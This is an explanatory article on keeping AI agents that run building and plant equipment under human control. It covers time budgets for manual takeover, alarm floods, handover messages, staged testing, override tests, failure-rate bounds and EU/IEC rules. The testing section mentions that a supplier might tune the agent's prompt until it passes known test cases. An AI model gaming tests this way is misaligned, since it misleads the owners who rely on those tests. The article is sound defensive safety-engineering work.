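The servers began to fail after 109 minutes, but the technicians had to act earlier, before the water became too warm for a restart. Once it was too warm, the planned remedy could not work, and staff had to shut down the servers to let the water cool. An owner should therefore base the time allowed for a manual takeover on whichever comes first, the harm itself or the point at which the remedy stops working.

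Invented figures can illustrate how tight such a time budget can be. Suppose detection takes 2 minutes, diagnosis 5, the decision 3 and the climb to the roof 10. Each restart then takes 8 minutes, including the walk to the next chiller. The water in the two busiest halls becomes too warm after 80 minutes, and those halls need at least four chillers. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, one standby unit had started, so in theory three more would have been enough.

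| How the technicians work | Third chiller for the busy halls would start after | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One team, building by building, busy halls last | 108 minutes | 28 minutes too late |
| Two teams, in the same order | 68 minutes | 12 minutes |
| One team, busy halls first | 44 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Two teams, busy halls first | 36 minutes | 44 minutes |

Microsoft considered both remedies. It said in its preliminary review that the night team was too small for such a large site, and temporarily raised it from three technicians to seven. In its later review, it concluded that the original three could have prevented the outage by restarting the chillers in order of heat load. Either change is enough in the invented example, and changing the order is much cheaper. Someone would need to know which halls are hottest, and an agent could supply that list within seconds.

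The decision to shut down also came late, 64 minutes after the first service alerts. Microsoft said it was improving its reports of the water temperature so that staff could decide sooner, according to Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data center control system cyber incident* (2023). A site can save more time by choosing in advance the temperature at which an orderly shutdown begins, so that staff don't have to weigh the effects of an outage while the room heats up.

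Microsoft also changed its software so that the chillers would restart automatically. Michael Hughes, who ran its data centres in the region, said "you never want to deploy humans to fix problems" if software can do it. That is a good rule for a task as simple as restarting a chiller, but the automatic restart had also failed, so the site still needs people who can restart the chillers by hand.

### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

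At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the operators were already in the control room and had hours to act. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the plant. A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid backed up and overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. An outlet pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded more than four hours after the trouble began. The accident injured 26 people, none seriously.

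In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If it takes 30 seconds to read and think about an alarm, two people sharing the work would have needed about 69 minutes to get through them all.

ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management, treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most a person can manage. It defines more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. The rate at Milford Haven was about 257 in ten minutes. Divided equally between two operators, that was more than 60 times the manageable number for each.

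HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, says the alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens also lacked a process overview, which would have helped the operators see that liquid was entering the column but not leaving it. The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The alarm flood explains only the last few minutes. For most of the morning the operators had time, but they lacked a clear picture of the process and a firm rule for when to shut the unit down. One such rule is to shut down if nobody can explain within 30 minutes where the liquid is going.

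Ranking alarms by importance seems to help in a flood. In part of a larger experiment, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of three scenarios, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a colleague outside would supposedly need to repair the cooling. Those with ranked alarms failed less often, though the number of alarms was about the same. In the two easier scenarios, which had no flood, ranking made no clear difference to failures.

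This is only moderate evidence. A difference in failures this large would occur by chance 3.4% of the time, but the researchers made 31 comparisons between the two groups, so one or two could easily look significant by luck. Professional operators might also respond differently. Still, the result fits what happened at Milford Haven, and ranking alarms takes little effort.

An agent can make an alarm flood worse by adding its own message to every alarm. It would be more useful if it grouped 40 alarms under one likely cause, such as "liquid is not leaving the column". The original alarms should stay one click away in case the agent is wrong, and a safety alarm should always sound separately, whatever group the agent puts it in.

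### The hardest work with the least practice

People usually take over from an agent when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, so operators have fewer tasks but are left with the ones designers couldn't work out how to automate.

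Automating a process removes the practice operators need to take over by hand. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners tend to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an expert who only watches a screen will gradually become a beginner again. When that person takes over and the temperature swings, it is hard to tell whether the equipment is faulty or the operator has misjudged a command.

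Automation also leaves operators knowing less about the plant's present condition. Some operators of manually controlled plants came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person called to an emergency doesn't have that time. If they need 15 minutes to understand the situation and the tank will overflow in ten, they won't be able to respond in time.

Watching the automation all day doesn't fully prepare operators to take over by hand. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge said that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer was installed because it decides faster and uses more information than a person, a supervisor can't check its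 every decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the warning that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. This matters more as experienced operators retire. In 1983, former manual operators were supervising the new automatic systems, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have their skills. If a building's owner hires its first engineer after installing an agent, nobody on staff will have run the building by hand.

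### What experiments have found

Later experiments support much, but not all, of this argument. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two tasks by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught most of the failures. The danger therefore seems greatest when a person has other work and the automation has been dependable, as is the case for most building managers with a good agent.

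The evidence on manual skill is more mixed. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about physical skills, at least for people who once learned them well, but right about mental ones. Technicians will probably remember how to operate a valve by hand but may have trouble working out which one to use.

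Automation can also help a person under pressure. Bainbridge reported an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit. In another study she cited, computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. So an agent that helps during a complicated start-up might only distract the operator when the workload is light.

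The best reply to the whole argument is that automation prevents many of the emergencies people would otherwise have to handle. Suppose a plant under manual control has ten emergencies a year and its practised operators handle 98% of them, leaving 0.2 accidents a year. Automation cuts the emergencies to one a year, but the operators are out of practice and handle only 90%. The plant then has 0.1 accidents a year, half as many as before, even though its operators are five times as likely to fail in any one emergency.

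That reply is persuasive, and a site shouldn't keep a process manual just to keep its staff in practice. But it doesn't justify neglecting their training. If drills raise their success rate from 90% to 95%, accidents halve again, to 0.05 a year. The benefit of automation also depends on it preventing serious emergencies as well as minor ones. If the one emergency that remains each year is so difficult that operators fail half the time, the plant has 0.5 accidents a year, which is more than it had before automation.

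### What the agent must hand over

Because the person taking over hasn't had half an hour to get a feel for the process, the agent's software should supply what that half hour would have taught. Take the 8 m tank from the earlier examples. At 2:10 a.m. the agent notices that the gauge has shown 6.00 m for ten minutes with the pump running. It sends "pump off", but water keeps flowing in, so it calls the operator. A useful message would contain five things:

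| What the operator needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Current state | Water is entering at 2 m³ a minute. The level is probably about 6.40 m. |
| Last commands | "Pump off" sent at 2:10. Not confirmed: the flow has not changed. |
| What the agent was trying to do | Fill the tank to 7.50 m by 3 a.m. |
| Readings it distrusts | The level gauge, stuck at 6.00 m since 2:00. |
| Time left | Start closing the inlet valve by hand by 2:44. |

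The deadline allows for measurement errors. The gauge may have read 2 cm too low at 2:00, and the flow may be 5% higher than the meter shows, so the water could be rising 4.2 cm a minute. It could then reach the brim in 198 ÷ 4.2 = 47 minutes, at 2:47. The valve takes three minutes to close, so if the walk to the tank takes ten minutes, the operator must leave by 2:34. A clock time is better than "34 minutes left", which is wrong if someone reads it late.

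The handover message should state the agent's goal and the reason for it, so the operator can decide whether to abandon the goal. For example, if the agent was trying to fill a tank by morning, the operator may not know whether the water is needed for something important, such as firefighting, or whether the agent was only taking advantage of cheap electricity at night. The message should also separate measurements from the agent's explanation of them, because the explanation may be wrong.

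A crashed agent can't write a handover message, so the local controller should store the last commands and their confirmations. The agent can add its goal and any uncertainties each time it renews its authority through the heartbeat timer, so this information is only a few minutes old when the agent stops.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Suppose a cooling surface is slowly clogging and the agent opens the cooling valve a little further each day. The temperature stays at 150 °C all week while the valve goes from 40% open to 95%. On Saturday the valve reaches 100%, the temperature begins to climb, and the agent hands the operator a process with no spare cooling. The agent should have told the operator about the valve on Wednesday. An agent should report how hard the equipment is working as well as the result,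 and call someone while the equipment still has spare capacity.

### Approval, veto or a call when something goes wrong

How quickly a person can take over also depends on what that person was doing before. There are three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Time to respond | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | As long as the agent can wait | People stop reading when there are too many requests | Rare actions that are hard to undo, such as draining a tank |
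| The agent announces an action and a person can veto it | The waiting period, for example ten minutes | Silence counts as consent, even if nobody is there | Slow changes in a staffed control room |
| The agent calls a person only for exceptions | Whatever is left before harm when the call comes | The person arrives without knowing the situation | Slow processes with a safe automatic fallback |

Requiring approval keeps the operator best informed, but only if there are few requests, so it works better for a plan covering several hours than for each step. Bainbridge pointed out that for people to check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods they can follow and work at their pace, even when that is less efficient. An owner who wants operators to check the agent's decisions before approving them therefore has to accept that it will sometimes save less energy.

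A veto works only if someone is present to use it. To confirm this, the operator could press a button every two hours. If nobody does, the agent stops making changes and the ordinary controller takes over. Someone can press the button without having read the announcements, though, so a veto is a poor safeguard against a subtle mistake.

Most small sites will want to call someone only for exceptions, because then nobody has to sit at a screen, but the full time budget applies. A person asleep at home may need five minutes to wake up and read the message and another 30 to drive in. If the call about the tank comes at 2:11, that person could arrive at 2:46, after the 2:44 deadline, so the site needs either a night operator or an independent switch that closes the inlet. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds, and that if there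 isn't one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

A site can combine the three arrangements. The agent might change an office's setpoints freely within limits, announce a boiler shutdown ten minutes ahead, and ask before draining the heating system. But everyone has to know which one applies to which equipment. Otherwise the operator may assume the agent is handling a fault while the agent is waiting for the operator.

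Researchers have begun to study the effort of checking AI advice in control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a control-room experiment in which participants rated how much they trusted an AI system's suggestions, how much extra work the suggestions caused, and whether the benefits justified that work. They also rated how important it was to check a suggestion against the written procedure. Any site that tries an agent could ask its own operators the same questions.

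*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes a trial with working operators at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the software would log how long each answer took. The trial would also count manual interventions, with the goal of reducing them over time. A fall could mean that the assistant is good, or that operators have stopped checking it or no longer feel able to intervene. Timing the same operators with the assistant switched off would help distinguish these explanations. Published results from professional operators working with AI advice are still hard to find, so an owner will have to rely mainly on local trials.

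### Drills that test the budget

Microsoft had a written procedure for restarting chillers, but it was slow to carry out when so many failed at once. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, told DatacenterDynamics that a well-designed drill might have helped the staff or shown that the site needed more of them. A useful drill would have started with 13 failed chillers, at night, with the usual three technicians, because staff would probably have handled a single failure well.

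A drill should time each part of the budget separately, because the remedies differ. If staff are slow to notice a problem, they need a better alarm. If they take too long to reach the hand control, it needs to be closer or the night shift needs another person. Staff who are slow to decide are usually unsure what they are allowed to do, so the owner can put in writing that anyone on duty may switch the agent off without asking.

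The slowest drill matters more than the average. If four drills take 12, 14, 15 and 31 minutes and the limit is 25, one in four was too late, even though the average is 18. The experienced technician may have been on holiday during the slowest drill, and will sometimes be away in a real emergency too.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that isn't possible. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. For an office building, an hour of manual control a week is probably enough, on a day when the weather makes the job moderately difficult. Operators of a plant that might have to run by hand for days, as some American water utilities did in 2026, also need to practise working a whole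 shift by hand, including the paperwork and the handover to the next crew.

The pilots' results suggest that operators should spend most of their practice on diagnosis. An instructor can give the operator a handover message with one false reading and ask what is wrong, which takes ten minutes at a desk and puts no equipment at risk. The faults should vary, because people who have rehearsed only one failure may mistake others for it. Some exercises should teach a general method, such as a mass balance, for diagnosing faults that no one has anticipated.

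Secretly making the agent fail is an unwise way to keep operators alert. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it. They might then ignore a correct warning. It is better to tell staff that drills happen every month, without giving the date, and to mark every simulated reading clearly so that nobody mistakes a real emergency for an exercise.

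Bainbridge concluded her discussion of training by saying that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get regular practice if an agent calls for help every week, but if it calls only once in three years, the owner needs to pay for drills and should count that cost against the expected savings from the agent.

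## Testing the agent and the overrides

A drill shows whether people can take over, but it takes separate tests to show whether the agent's commands are safe and whether the controller rejects the bad ones. Those tests should start where a mistake can do no harm and move to live equipment only if the agent keeps passing.

### Six stages

NIST's research plan for AI in building controls begins with a simulation. The most promising programs then go to a laboratory with real chillers and air-handling equipment before anyone deploys them in large buildings. An owner can use smaller steps. Here is one possible plan for an office, with example figures:

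| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past data | The list of harmful commands is complete and a year of readings is available | The agent proposes a command that breaks a constraint |
| 2. Simulation with injected faults | Ten replays of every chosen day have produced no such command | The simulated building becomes dangerous, or the agent explains away a false reading |
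| 3. Real controllers, simulated building | The agent has passed 300 varied fault runs in a row | A controller accepts a command it should refuse, or an override doesn't hold |
| 4. Advice only, on the live site | Every limit and fallback has worked on the real controllers | Staff reject a proposal as unsafe |
| 5. Narrow live control: one floor, 20–22 °C, staffed hours | Four weeks of advice contained no unsafe proposal, and the overrides have passed their tests on site | A protective device trips, the agent repeatedly hits its limits, or someone can't take over in time |
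| 6. Wider control, one system at a time | Narrow control has run for three months, including cold weather | Any of the stage 5 events occurs, or the model, prompt or equipment changes |

The owner should write down these conditions before the work starts, because people who have spent months on a project find it easy to excuse one bad command. After a stop, someone finds and fixes the cause, and the count for that stage restarts from zero. If an earlier stage could have caught the fault, the agent returns to that stage.

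Replay takes little effort, but the recorded data doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent lowers the setpoint to 18 °C at 10 p.m. The recording still shows 21 °C at midnight because the old controller kept the heating on. From then on, the agent is responding to temperatures that its own decision would have changed. Replay can therefore test single decisions but not a whole night of them. It is most useful for the days in the archive with the most serious problems, such as the day a sensor failed. Each day needs several runs because a language model's answers can vary.

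In a simulated building, a tester can freeze a sensor, jam a valve, delay the agent's answer by two minutes or override the damper, and see how the building reacts. The tester also needs a good conventional controller for comparison, since beating a badly tuned thermostat proves little. For this comparison, NIST uses ASHRAE Guideline 36, a published set of high-performance control sequences for heating and ventilation.

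The third stage uses the same models of controller that will run the site. NIST has a testbed of this kind, which connects commercial control hardware and software to a simulated building. This stage can expose mistakes in how the agent connects to the controllers, such as sending degrees Fahrenheit to a controller that uses Celsius or writing at the operator's priority level.

Having the agent give advice on the live site also tests it against real weather, worn equipment and people who open windows. Letting it control equipment within a narrow range then shows how the building responds to its commands. That range has to be set in the controller, not the prompt. The limit will reduce savings for a while, as it did in DeepMind's staged rollout.

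### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose an agent makes dangerous mistakes at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). When *rT* equals 3, that chance is 5%. So after *T* hours without a dangerous failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3 ÷ *T*

| Time without a dangerous failure | Upper bound per hour | Rate the record can't rule out |
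|---|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | One every 12 days |
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | One every 4 months |
| 10 years (87,600 hours) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | One every 3.3 years |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | One every 11 years |

The first row is the length of the Yokkaichi trial, though that agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound. Four weeks of safe advice, even at 288 proposals a day, are also compatible with one unsafe proposal every nine days. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *T*, and showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour then takes 54 years.

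A limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is not especially strict. IEC 61508 doesn't let designers assume a lower rate for a control system unless they build it to the standard's requirements for safety systems. The second-lowest of the standard's four safety levels requires a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and demonstrating that would take more than 340 years of running the agent.

Testing a heating controller for 34 years is impractical, so the evidence for safety has to come from somewhere else. After a year without a dangerous command, an agent might still send up to three a year. Suppose the single shut-off valve from the earlier example, separate from the agent and proof-tested yearly, blocks those commands. The formula for frequent demands then gives about one accident in 84 years. Showing the same result by testing the agent alone would take about 250 years. The evidence for the valve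 comes from the many similar valves in service, which let engineers estimate its failure rate. The valve protects only against the hazard it was installed for, so if an agent can cause four hazards, engineers must provide protection against each.

The 3 ÷ *T* rule also assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. Three months of spring weather add many hours to *T* but include no hard frost. A long run of small errors is also little help in predicting large ones. In Du and Chan's model, the size of a language model's errors may follow a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which very large errors are rare but more common than the usual small ones would suggest.

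### What simulation and parallel sites add

Simulation can supply the hours quickly. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If each decision takes ten seconds, one copy of the agent would need about 417 days, and 30 copies could finish in two weeks.

Those hours would support a claim only about the simulated building. A simulator of the Taum Sauk reservoir written before the accident would probably have assumed that the level sensors stayed in place, so an agent could have run it for a simulated century without encountering the fault that destroyed the real reservoir. NIST warns that its own simulation, though calibrated against its laboratory, doesn't capture all the changing and random behaviour of real equipment.

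Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving they are rare. A real pipe sensor may fail once in ten years, but a simulated one can fail 300 times in a morning. If the agent responds safely every time, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, on its failure rate for that kind of fault. The runs have to differ in weather, timing and equipment load, or they amount to one test repeated 300 times.

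Parallel sites, by contrast, expose the agent to real faults. Running the same agent in 34 offices for a year produces about 300,000 hours of operation. If the offices are alike and none has a dangerous failure, the average rate across them is probably below 10⁻⁵ an hour. But each office still has only one year of its own evidence, so the average can look excellent even if one office is dangerous because of an unusual flue.

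The sites aren't fully independent either. They share a model, a supplier and perhaps a cloud provider, so one bad update could affect all 34 on the same night. A year at 34 sites also includes only one winter. An owner who hears that an agent has "a million hours of operation" should ask how many of those hours involved the same version, similar equipment and a difficult season.

### After a change of model or prompt

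Failure-free hours count only for the version of the agent that was running at the time. A new model or prompt may be better on average and still cause a mistake that the old one never did. Even adding a short instruction to the prompt, such as "keep energy costs as low as possible", may change thousands of decisions.

If the supplier replaces the model every three months, no version runs for more than about 2,190 hours, so even a record with no failures can't rule out one dangerous failure a month. Hours from earlier versions provide some evidence, since two versions of a model probably share many strengths and weaknesses, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much those hours should count. The cautious course is to exclude them when setting safety limits.

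Conventional safety engineering has the same problem with modified software. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's software requirements includes rules for organisations that modify safety software, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*. IEC says the new edition also revises the standard's guidance on "proven in use" arguments, which use a component's service record as evidence, with new explanations and examples.

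Evidence about parts that haven't changed remains valid, so not every change requires every test:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt or the agent's tools | Stages 1, 2 and 4, the stage 3 tests of its commands, then narrow live control |
| Gateway or controller program | Stage 3 and all override tests |
| Sensor moved, or new equipment | The hazard analysis, then every test involving that equipment |
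| New night staff | The unaided takeover |
| No known change for a year | All override tests |

Repeating stages 1 and 2 can be almost entirely automatic if the owner keeps the recorded days and fault runs. The testers should withhold some of these cases from the supplier. Otherwise the supplier may adjust the prompt until the agent passes those particular ones.

### Testing the overrides

Most of the override tests need only a technician, a stopwatch and an empty building. The agent should keep sending commands during the tests, because an override that works while the agent is idle may fail when the agent's commands conflict with it.

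The technician pulls the network cable just after the agent has sent an unusual command, and times how long the ordinary program takes to replace that command. Each link needs its own test, since losing the internet is different from losing the connection between the gateway and the boiler. After an hour, the technician reconnects the cable and checks that no old command arrives.

A power-failure test should cut the power at the breaker, because a shutdown from a menu gives the software time to close valves that would stay open in a real power cut. Any backup battery needs to be tested with the mains off for as long as the battery is supposed to last.

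To test how the agent handles a false reading, the technician should unplug the sensor and then replace it with a device that sends a steady 20 °C. The second test is needed because a plausible wrong value is harder to detect than a missing one. In both tests, the separate protection has to work whether or not the agent notices the fault.

Testers press every stop button, including any that are hard to reach, while someone watches the fan itself rather than the screen. After the reset, the fan must remain stopped even while the agent is sending it a start command.

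The takeover test should use whoever is on duty at night. The tester might say, "It's 31 °C on the second floor and the heating won't turn down," and then keep quiet. The supplier's engineer should be out of the room, because they could give away the answer just by glancing at the right switch. The test can reveal problems that inspecting the software would not, such as a guard who can't find the plant-room key.

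### A one-page acceptance record

The pass marks come from the time available before harm, and the owner sets them before anyone starts the stopwatch. Each timed test runs three times and the slowest time counts, except that a person can do the takeover test unprepared only once. This is an invented record for the office:

| Details | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model version 4.1, prompt revision 17, gateway rules revision 6 |
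| Conditions | Building empty, 2 °C outside, agent sending commands throughout |
| People | Technician, building manager as witness, two night guards |

| Test | Pass mark | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the agent's network cable | Ordinary program in control within 12 min | 10 min 4 s | Pass |
| Reconnect with an old command waiting | Command discarded, agent read-only | Both | Pass |
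| Cut power to the boiler controller | Fuel valve closed within 5 s | 2 s | Pass |
| Cut power to the locks | Exits open with one push, street door locked from outside | Both | Pass |
| Unplug the room sensor | "Fault" shown within 1 min | 20 s | Pass |
| Send a false 20 °C from the pipe sensor and chill the separate frost thermostat to 4 °C | Boiler starts within 2 min | 50 s | Pass |
| Stop the pump while the agent sends "boiler on" | Flame out within 10 s | 6 s | Pass |
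| Press each of the four fan stops, then reset | Fan still within 8 s, no restart | 7 s, no restart | Pass |
| Operator sets the damper to 80% | Stays there for 1 hour | 1 hour | Pass |
| Sound the fire alarm while the agent sends "lock" | Escape doors unlocked within 2 s | 1.4 s | Pass |
| First guard takes over the heating unaided | 15 min | 22 min | **Fail:** key in manager's desk |
| Second guard, with the key moved to the guard post | 15 min | 9 min | Pass |

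The decision is to accept the agent for one floor during staffed hours. The record expires after 12 months, or sooner if any version number in it changes. It includes the failed test because whoever next moves the key needs to know why the key was there.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The relevant standards and EU laws are all in the middle of changing:

| Rule | Current position | Next date |
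|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, functional safety | Second edition (2010) in use | Third edition expected in early 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted, main rules not yet in application | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Duties postponed | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, safety components in regulated products | Duties postponed | 2 August 2028 |

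The expected date of the third edition of IEC 61508 comes from The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft divides AI into technology classes. Broadly, engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards, class II needs extra methods, and class III has no adequate set of methods yet. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the draft covers class I, and class II in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III, which probably includes large language models. The matching line in the draft software requirements lists classes II and III but doesn't make clear whether they are covered. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of its third part, on examples, in April 2026.

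An owner can act before this is settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. An owner who uses one can treat the agent as an untrusted controller and build the cut-off to meet the existing standard.

**The Machinery Regulation.** Its start date is easy to get wrong. A correction moved it from 14 to 20 January 2027, as IBF Solutions shows, but Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) still gave the old one in October. The regulation applies to manufacturers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine can take on a manufacturer's duties. Several requirements in the text from the Council of the EU (2023) closely match the tests above:

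- Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard.
- The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it may only permit a restart.
- Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not create a hazard.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where the change could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning.

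Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying autonomy must also stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

It is unclear whether a model still counts as "self-evolving" once its training has finished. Intertek (2025), a testing company, concludes that even "frozen" models probably do, because their behaviour evolved during training. That reading would also bring testing companies more work, and a court might disagree. According to the European Parliament, compulsory assessment by an outside body covers only those self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions, so an agent that only adjusts production speed would not normally need it.

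Manufacturers have little official help so far. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission has released only some chapters of its guide, as a "temporary and partial publication". In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups complained that the cybersecurity requirements were unclear and lacked agreed standards. They asked for a delay, but the July 2026 amendments didn't include one.

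**The AI Act.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made those amendments, also changed how the AI Act treats machinery. The high-risk requirements for AI in machines will now come through the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer should need one assessment instead of two, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The Commission still has to write those requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general rules from January 2027, before the AI requirements apply.

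The AI Act still directly covers other regulated products, including lifts and gas appliances, and separately lists safety components used in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Requirements for high-risk systems will include risk management, logging, technical documents and human oversight.

### Where a language-model agent falls through

The amended AI Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation and performance optimisation, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an agent sold to save energy might switch an old gas boiler. If the office has a working cut-off and damper interlock, a bad command wastes gas, but without them it can poison people. The same software could arguably be a safety component in an office without these protections and not in one that has them,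 and the supplier may never see either building.

A component's high-risk status also depends on whether the product it belongs to requires an outside assessment. It is unclear how this applies when an owner buys a general-purpose language model and connects it to a boiler installed ten years ago. An owner who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can become its legal "provider" and take on the duties that follow. The original supplier must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the owner could have to document the model without the supplier's help.

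The European Union's amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. They don't specify how many test runs an agent needs or what counts as a pass for a takeover.

Another gap is that high-risk systems already in use before the new duties start will generally be subject to them only after "significant changes in their designs", with separate rules for systems meant for public authorities. It is an open question whether replacing one language model with another counts as such a change. Before signing, an owner can ask the supplier to state in writing which equipment the agent is meant to control, who its legal provider is on this site, and who pays for the tests when the model changes.
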